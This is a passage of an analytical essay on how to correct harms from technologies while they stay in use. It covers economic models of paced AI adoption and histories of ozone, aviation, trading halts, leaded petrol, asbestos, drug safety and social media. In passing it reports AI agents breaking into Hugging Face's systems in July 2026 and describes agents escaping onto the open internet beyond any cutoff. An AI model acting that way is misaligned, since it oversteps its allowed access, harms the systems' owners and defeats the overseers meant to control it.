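The last row shows that irreversible harm alone does not justify waiting. If the tests reveal nothing, the schools face the same gamble a year later with only one year of benefit left, so adopting now is better in both columns. But if the tests work and the schools cannot go back after adopting, a longer future strengthens the case for waiting. Each extra year is worth 8 to schools that waited and only 2 to schools that adopted at once, because those that adopted at once may be stuck with a harmful tutor.

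Economists who have modelled the regulation of AI reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about learning and reversibility.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (working paper 2023, journal publication 2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns by waiting. They imagine an economy with many sectors, such as education, banking and medicine. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that the chatbots hurt students.

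Nobody knows at the start whether the flaw exists, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of a flaw is 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to reveal itself. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has dropped to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It drops by the same amount no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

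A sector should adopt the new technology once this year's benefit exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector then cannot switch back, times the value it would lose from then on. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt first, and the most vulnerable should wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later if the new technology's advantage is large enough.

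Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage is proportional to the technology's power, reasoning that a better tool for spreading disinformation, for example, does more harm. If the technology improves faster, the damage also grows faster in a sector that can't stop using it.

The other reason is how people value the future. Suppose they discount it at 4% a year, so a benefit next year counts for about 4% less than the same benefit today. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, its growth almost cancels the discount, and benefits many decades away count nearly as much as today's. Waiting a few years then gives up only a small part of the total, while getting stuck with a harmful technology could ruin nearly all of it. The present value of damage that continues forever is this year's damage divided by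 the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Permanent damage is therefore about 71 times this year's if growth is 2.6% (a gap of 1.4 percentage points), and 500 times if growth is 3.8% (a gap of 0.2 points).

In the example, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology would be stuck after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Both figures are illustrative, and the 60-year figure depends on a growth rate that nearly equals the discount rate. The general result also has limits, because faster growth makes the new technology more attractive too, and early on this can outweigh the reasons for caution.

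Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know a great deal about every sector to set them. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and ban it in the riskiest ones until a set date. This would restrict where people use AI but not the training of new models, so development could continue, even though Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model is one of the main economic arguments for going slowly.

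### When people learn only by using the technology

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) objects that Acemoglu and Lensman get their result by assuming that people can learn about harms without using AI, which he calls "lab learning". Lab learning works for products that behave much the same in the laboratory as outside it, such as many drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, an early trial might find that a chatbot makes students lazy and miss the benefits of personal tuition that appear once schools have adapted, and the regulator would then block a useful product.

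Gans therefore builds a two-period model in which harm can be discovered only by using AI. A planner, standing in for a government that cares about everybody's welfare, decides how widely to adopt AI in each period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

If the planner can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours adopting AI everywhere at once, even if the planner is somewhat pessimistic. With the payoffs of the AI tutor, adoption has an expected loss in the first year whenever the chance of harm is above 25%. But a planner who can drop the tutor after that year should adopt it everywhere as long as the chance is below 40%, because using it in the first year shows whether it is worth keeping in the second.

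If adoption is irreversible, the planner should often start with only some of the schools, because the trial may reveal the harm while the other schools can still avoid it. With a 20% chance of harm, putting the tutor in every school is worth 4 and waiting without learning anything is worth 2, but starting with half the schools is worth 4.5. With a 26% chance of harm, adopting everywhere would lose 0.8 on average and never adopting would be worth nothing, but starting with half the schools would still be worth 1.35. The chance to learn can therefore justify a partial start whether the planner would otherwise have adopted everywhere or not at all.

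Gans's case for speed assumes that harms show up quickly once many people use the product. Dosing errors and grief over a retired chatbot fit this assumption fairly well. Slow harms, such as the cancers that worried Goodin, fit it badly because fast adoption exposes everyone before anyone has learned of the harm. Gans's model is also about how widely people use AI, so it does not show that developers must train more capable AI systems to learn about harms.

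Gans also considers spending on ways to soften the harm, such as better security or support for people who lose their jobs. If adoption is reversible, this spending weakens the reason to adopt quickly, because finding out early about a smaller harm is less valuable. It could also strengthen the case for rapid adoption by making mistakes less harmful.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

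In practice people learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines them in a model with one company and one regulator. The technology is either good or bad for society, and neither party knows which. In each period the company chooses how far to scale it up, but it can never scale it back down. Scaling up can mean developing the technology further or releasing it more widely. Both parties learn more as the scale increases and as time passes, and the company may know things that the regulator does not. The company is too willing to take risks, because it gains more than its share from success or does not bear all the harm.

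Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a ceiling on the scale of the technology, and the company may do as it likes below it. The ceiling is how far the regulator would scale up the technology if it were in charge and knew only what it knows now. Good news raises the ceiling faster. If the news is bad enough, the ceiling stays where it is, which halts scaling.

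They prove that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. A rule's worst-case guarantee is the level of welfare that society would get if the company turned out to be the least favourable kind.

No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the company may know nothing that the regulator does not. The speed limit guarantees that result. A company that scales up as fast as the limit allows does exactly what the regulator would have done. A company that goes more slowly must have a reason for caution, such as private bad news or a wish to wait for more evidence. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, a reason that persuades the company should persuade society too.

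Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is time-consistent, which means that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later, whatever has happened since. Many tough-sounding rules lack this property. For example, a regulator might threaten to ban a product permanently if the company exceeds an early limit. If the company exceeds it and the product looks valuable, the regulator will be tempted to give in, and a company that expects this will ignore the threat. An adaptive speed limit avoids this problem because the ceiling at every point is the one the regulator would choose anyway. It is the only time-consistent rule among those that offer the best guarantee regardless of what the company privately knows or wants.

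The guarantee protects society against what the regulator doesn't know about the company, but not against the regulator's mistakes about the technology. If the regulator badly underestimates how much damage a bad technology would do, the limit will be too high. The theorems also don't give a number for the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it.

They do not treat their result as support for the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, which they think now looks premature because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A regulator following their rule would have to decide how much that incident should lower the ceiling for the next models.

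### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a race between developers. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company, Gans models a single planner, and Acemoglu and Lensman model companies that choose whether to adopt a technology but do not compete to build it. In a race, a developer who waits may not prevent the harm. If one company holds back its AI tutor for a year of tests and the schools buy a rival's untested tutor instead, the pupils are no safer and the cautious company has lost its customers. A government that can bind every company avoids this problem at home but still faces it with other countries. Amodei's call for democracies to coordinate a slower pace was an attempt to deal with this international problem.

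The basic versions of the models also leave out repairs, so the only response to bad news is to use the technology less or stop expanding it. But many AI harms have less drastic remedies, such as making the dosing chatbot ask which syrup a parent has. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension in which people gradually find ways to make a bad technology safe. Going slowly then has a second benefit, because it gives people time to find those ways before the technology reaches a scale at which the harm is harder to fix.

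The most important omission for correction is the time between learning about a harm and acting on it. In all three models, the response follows as soon as the evidence arrives. Nobody has to persuade a manager, draft a law or win a court case, so detection accounts for almost the whole correction lag. Adding these steps can reverse the result. Suppose that schools can drop a harmful AI tutor, but the government needs the whole second year to decide that they should. The pupils then suffer the harm in both years, as they would if nobody could undo it. Adopting the tutor at once is then worth 4 instead of 10, while waiting for reliable tests is still worth 8.

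## Which technologies were corrected while in use?

It took 15 years to act on evidence of harm to the ozone layer, often several years to act on evidence of harm in airline safety, and five weeks to act after a sudden crash in computerised stock trading. All three are usually counted as successes, and people kept using each technology while others corrected it. But only computerised trading was changing roughly as fast as AI.

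### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone there absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC spray cans, and several countries, including the United States, banned most of them in the late 1970s. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012), CFC use kept growing worldwide despite these bans. A timeline from the University at Albany shows the market expanding again in the 1980s.

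In 1974 a scientific paper warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), and its first limit, a freeze on CFC use at the 1986 level, took effect in July 1989, 15 years after the 1974 warning.

The original Montreal Protocol was too weak, since it required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But its negotiators had made it easy to tighten. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years, and the member countries can then vote to speed up the cuts. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The decision binds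 every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. Members have to ratify a change only if it adds a new chemical.

Members of the Montreal Protocol used its adjustment procedure in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC use by 2000 instead of halving it, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members took the London decision on 29 June 1990, and it came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The lag for this tightening was about eight months, compared with 15 years for the first limit.

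Manufacturers switched from CFCs to other gases, and nobody restricted refrigeration itself. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes rapid growth in demand for air conditioning. But the switch caused a new problem, because hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs too, and world production and use of them peaked in 2023.

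Countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. That assessment is still the latest available in full, as the next core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

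Checking that the treaty worked took even longer than agreeing on it. The size of the ozone hole depends on the weather as well as on chemicals, so data from a single year can be misleading. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which the US agency NOAA (2026) attributed to unusual winds around Antarctica. NOAA scientists estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at peak levels. MIT News reported that it took until 2025 for researchers to show with 95% confidence that the hole was recovering, mainly because of the cuts in the chemicals.

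The treaty also has a loophole that its members have not closed. It does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that these leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The delay could be seven years at middle latitudes (Refindustry, *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*, 2026). Members had already postponed a decision on these chemicals in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

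Researchers can find such leaks only if somebody keeps measuring the air. In 2018 they noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell. But WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later the treaty's members failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

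### Airline safety

In aviation, the warnings are crashes and near misses, which keep occurring. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to require them.

According to a book review published by the LSE, near misses matter more as flying gets safer, because crashes become too rare to teach much. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report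 promptly.

Since the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have also worked together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. They study accident data, agree on the most useful measures and mostly adopt them voluntarily. The FAA says this work, together with new aircraft and regulations, cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

Airline travel has become much safer over the long run. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Not all of this improvement is due to correction. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how safety improved dramatically when jets began to replace propeller aircraft around 1958, and improved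 further with each generation of jets. In *Why flying is safer than ever and what we can learn* (2018), Clearfield and Tilcsik give most of the credit to good management and design.

Corrections in aviation can take years. After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby, and airlines had until the end of 1993 to install it. Warning signs can also be missed or ignored. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 very close calls between airliners and helicopters there in just over three years of data collected before the crash.

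Flying continued throughout, but regulators sometimes ground a particular model. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after new software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Regulators let the model keep flying until a second one crashed the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. They then grounded it for 20 months in the United States and for longer in some other countries.

### Why slow design changes matter

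Aviation relies on incident reports, investigation and technical fixes, which makes it look like a model for AI. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, has argued that this learning depends on designs that stay much the same for decades, and that AI lacks such designs.

Regulators expect a failure that could bring down an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Nobody can test for that, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than a thousand years to reach a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate reliability from shorter tests and models, which depend on assumptions about what could go wrong. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that such calculations cannot work in principle, even though airliners turn out to be about as reliable as engineers predict.

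Downer explains that manufacturers change their designs slowly, so lessons from earlier aircraft still apply to new ones. The real test of an airliner is the millions of hours that similar airliners have already flown. For example, in 1988 part of the roof tore off an ageing Boeing 737 over Hawaii. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses this case to explain why some accidents are unavoidable. Engineers had expected, on reasonable evidence, that a crack in the fuselage would stay contained, but the accident showed them that many tiny cracks could join up. They could then inspect and repair other ageing aircraft, because those had been built in much the same way.

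In *Rational Accidents*, Downer concludes that aviation's methods are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people believe. Nuclear reactors, for example, are far fewer than airliners and vary in design, and a society cannot tolerate many reactor accidents in order to learn from them.

An AI company that replaces its model every few months has a similar problem. If investigators take a year to understand a fault in an airliner, what they learn applies to aircraft that may fly for another 20 years. But an AI company may have replaced a faulty model three times in that year. The newest model may have the same fault, a different version of it or a new one that nobody has seen, and the old model's safety record is weak evidence about which.

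One advantage AI companies have over airlines is that they gain experience much faster. Airlines made about 38 million flights in 2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Improving passenger safety means changing how technology is designed*. If each of Gemini's billion monthly users opened the app just once a month, Gemini would have about 38 million conversations in little more than a day. A common fault with immediate effects could show up before the company replaces the model, but a harm that takes two years to appear will show up only after several models have been replaced.

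Some lessons also still apply when the model changes. A rule that an agent may not reach the open internet, or that a company must keep logs, doesn't depend on how a particular model works. For lessons that do, Downer's argument implies that companies should make smaller changes between models, so that experience with one remains relevant to the next. That would probably slow development. Aviation is therefore better evidence for pacing development than for correcting harms while development continues at full speed, although it doesn't support halting the use of the technology.

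### Stock trading by algorithm

The stock market crash of October 1987 led US exchanges to adopt market-wide trading halts for very large price falls, but in May 2010 they still had no common rule for halting trading in individual shares. On the afternoon of 6 May, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

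Staff of the two US market regulators published their explanation on 30 September 2010. A large investor had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed traders were passing the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold even faster. Futures prices stopped falling when the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.

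Regulators acted before they had this explanation. Encouraged by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), exchanges proposed a new rule, which the SEC approved on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. If the price of a large company's share moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. The SEC extended the rule to more shares that September and to nearly all of them in 2011. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake orders they said had contributed to the crash. Regulators did not need to know this for the pause to work, because trading stops whichever program is at fault.

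The first version of the rule could not prevent a bad trade, because it paused trading only afterwards. On 16 June 2010, for example, it paused trading in the Washington Post Company after mistaken trades had doubled the share price. From April 2013, a new system blocked trades outside a price band and paused trading only if the price stayed at the edge of the band.

The evidence on how well these halts work is mixed. On 24 August 2015, the new system paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. This made some funds harder to price, and the exchanges later changed how trading restarts. In March 2020, as share prices collapsed in the pandemic, 15-minute halts stopped the whole market on four days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that these halts had calmed the market without harming it. But its members had helped to run the system they were judging,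 and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile, as traders rush to sell before it.

A trading pause also protects prices better than it protects firms from their own software. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators never stopped algorithmic trading or required firms to develop it more slowly, and their main restrictions on it lasted minutes at a time.

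### What the successes have in common

The three cases share several conditions that made correction easier, and AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Ozone | Airliners | Stock trading | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear indicator | Ozone in the air | Accidents per flight | Prices | Incident reports, mostly without a count of uses |
| Few producers | A few large chemical companies | Boeing and Airbus make most large jets | Many traders, but few exchanges | Few frontier developers, but many people with downloaded models |
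| Substitutes | Other gases for most uses | Other aircraft | Little need, because pauses are short | Often for a faulty product, rarely for a dangerous ability |
| Body with power to act | Meeting of the treaty's members | FAA and its foreign counterparts | SEC | None that covers all developers |
| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Fast |

Aviation regulators can tell whether flying is getting safer because they know how many flights there were as well as how many crashed. A database of AI incidents, by contrast, can double in size because AI has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested in it.

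The number of producers behind an AI harm depends on the harm. A handful of companies train the most capable models. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of world output. But once a company releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without its safeguards. The ozone treaty restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and eventually every country joined. Governments could similarly restrict trade in AI chips, but that would not stop people from copying released weights.

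The availability of substitutes may be the biggest difference between AI and CFCs. The chlorine in CFCs destroyed ozone, but people only wanted cold food and working spray cans, so chemists could remove the harm and keep the benefit. DuPont also expected to sell the replacements, and it changed its mind about CFCs in March 1988, according to a Royal Society of Chemistry timeline. Correction was slower where chemists could not separate the harm from the benefit. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires, because there is no effective alternative. The dosing chatbot is like a refrigerator, because it can ask about the syrup's strength and remain just as useful. An agent that finds security flaws is more like halon, because the same skill serves defenders and criminals.

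These conditions do not guarantee success. Leaded petrol also had few producers and a measurable effect, but correcting it still took decades. The three successes also do not show how often correction works, since people remember them because they worked.

Stock trading is the closest of the three to AI, since firms change their programs constantly and a crash can develop in minutes. The SEC could respond without understanding every program because the trades passed through exchanges that it regulated, and the exchanges' computers could stop trading automatically. Companies that run AI models on their own servers could install similar cutoffs, and some of the systems in Perez's study already had them. But there is no equivalent of an exchange for a downloaded model or for an agent that has escaped onto the open internet. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of 6 May 2010 afterwards,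 whereas Hugging Face could not undo the break-in of July 2026.

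## Where did correction come too late?

Governments began to limit lead in petrol about 50 years after a scientist first warned them. Britain made rules about asbestos dust 33 years after the first warning, then barely enforced them for another 38. Both histories appear in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor, two collections of case studies on hazards. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked every author when the first credible warning came and what the authorities then did.

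### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. He knew that alcohol worked too, and that October he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend containing 30% alcohol. But alcohol from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon, and the companies expected to make more money from lead, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

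The first warning came in October 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the industry about it. Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of lead, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

About a dozen workers who made the compound had died by 1925, and New York State banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The industry answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public. It suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. The committee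 found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and asked for long-term research at public expense, which the government never funded. The halt in sales achieved little, and for the next 40 years the industry ran and funded all the studies of the compound.

The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the compound, and later in Mexican farmers. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson had learned to keep stray lead out of rock samples while working out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he showed that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors, which meant that the people Kehoe had used for comparison were contaminated too.

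Correction came partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit to meet a new clean-air law. Germany limited the lead in petrol from 1972. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered reductions in 1973, but the manufacturers sued, and the rule survived only on appeal in 1976. The United States finished removing lead from petrol in 1995. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

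The remedy worked quickly once governments adopted it. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. But lead's damage to a child's brain is mostly permanent, so the remedy came too late for the children of the 1950s and 1960s.

Needleman took part in the history he wrote. His 1979 study linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ, and the industry attacked his character. He recalls a man from DuPont saying, after a lot of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million developing a substitute because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is one person's memory of a dinner, but it fits the CFC case, in which DuPont expected to sell the replacements and changed its position.

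### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope, its particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. According to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, policy-makers received such reports and ignored them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said that all nine of his workmates in one room had died at about the age of thirty. The doctor added that factories were now more careful about dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

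No proper study was done until 1930. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job and in none with less than four. The government responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust. These covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the builders and insulation workers who handled the product afterwards. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. New regulations in 1969 tightened controls on factories but still neglected users of asbestos products.

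The cancers took longer to appear. Lung cancer typically follows the first exposure by 20 to 25 years, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, by about 40. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers can measure the harm from dust inhaled in 1930, factories have become less dusty, and their owners can say that today's conditions are safe. Nobody can disprove that for another 20 years, and by then the owners can make the same claim about newer conditions. An AI company can sincerely give the same answer if it has already replaced the model that researchers studied.

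Asbestos companies were to blame for some of the delay. In the 1950s the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale, and the directors tried to suppress the result. Asbestos companies also formed cartels that held back substitutes. Other people thought society could not do without asbestos. In 1967 *The Lancet* called a total ban "ludicrous", on the grounds that asbestos often had no replacement and could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos did prevent fires and make better brakes, but some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and most other uses had substitutes by the 1970s.

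Britain banned asbestos in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do so. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, soon after most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims the Dutch government expected by 2030.

The United States banned the last type of asbestos still in use there in March 2024. The Trump administration planned to reconsider the ban but dropped the plan in July 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*). In May 2026, three American companies were still using asbestos in manufacturing (Borst, *Chemical company drops challenge to EPA asbestos ban*, 2026). On 1 June, 128 years after Deane's report, an appeals court heard arguments about the ban (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Seeks Standing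 Evidence in EPA’s Asbestos Case*, 2026).

### How many warnings were false?

Critics could object that the agency chose these histories because they went wrong. Every case in the 2001 volume was a hazard that governments had missed. The editors also looked for rules against dangers that turned out not to exist, and invited industry to suggest examples, but they found none suitable.

The 2013 volume tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Many came from a handful of critics of regulation, including Aaron Wildavsky. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real. Four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation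 and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the rest were scares that governments had not acted on, or cases where the rule dealt with one risk and created another.

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms is probably too low, though their review does show that critics of regulation had been careless with their examples. The review concludes that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but its definition of a false alarm requires proof that something is harmless. Scientists find that very hard to prove, so the definition makes false alarms look rare. Some of the cases the review lists as unsettled may also turn out to be false alarms or groundless scares. One of these is the link between mobile phones and brain cancer, which the agency itself had warned about in 2007, 2009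 and 2011. In 2024, a review by Karipidis and colleagues for the World Health Organization found no link.

False alarms can also do harm. The response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks. Leaded petrol and asbestos show how correction can fail, but not how often it does. To learn how often warnings are right, somebody would have to list all the warnings scientists gave in a given year and check how each one turned out.

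### Medicines after approval

Medicines provide a less selected sample, because researchers can follow every drug that a regulator approves. For a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues took all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. HealthDay reported that 32% of the drugs had at least one later safety action. The 123 actions were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

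That time is counted from when a drug went on sale rather than from when it first hurt somebody, so the correction itself may have taken less time. The study also misses any harm that nobody noticed. But few products get as much scrutiny as medicines. Manufacturers must test them on people before selling them and report bad reactions afterwards, and the regulator has the power to act. Even so, about a third needed a correction, typically after four years on sale. A harm that grew as fast as the number of Gemini users would become about six times as large in that time.

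Newer figures look worse than the 2017 study's, but they cover more kinds of safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, 69% had a safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which the 2017 study did not count. Withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety communications affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. The shorter time to the first action may also reflect the wider definition.

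The share of rare-disease drugs corrected after approval depends on which safety changes count. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers 1999 to 2018, reports that 69% of these drugs had some later safety change but only 14.5% had a serious one, on average four years after approval.

Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions were more common for drugs when the FDA had asked for follow-up studies that included safety analyses. Of the 13 drugs with such a request, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This suggests that the analyses helped to find problems, though part of the difference could be that the FDA asked for them when it was already worried.

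For the worst drug side effects, finding the problem seems to take much longer than acting on it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* examines a small set of notorious cases, in which doctors published the first reports a median of 7.5 years after approval. Ten of the 13 new warnings came in the same year as the first report or the year after. The FDA may have known about some of these reactions before anyone published them, so its decisions could have been slower than they look.

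### Social media

Social media is the closest precedent for AI. A few companies change their products constantly, offer them free to billions of people and hold most of the data on the products' effects. No regulator has to approve the products before release.

Doctors raised concerns about social media early. In 2011, a year after Instagram's launch, the American Academy of Pediatrics warned parents about "Facebook depression". In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said publicly that its founders had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology.

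The companies meanwhile did their own research. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, collects much of the research that later became public through leaks and lawsuits. In research by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body-image issues worse, while one in five said it made them better. In 2020 Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury, in which people who left Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. One of its researchers warned that keeping the result secret would resemble what tobacco companies had done. Meta has since said it stopped the project because the method was flawed. That may be true, since participants knew they had given up the app and may have expected to feel better.

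Outsiders could not easily check because they had much less data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that academics and journalists had used to see what was spreading on its platforms.

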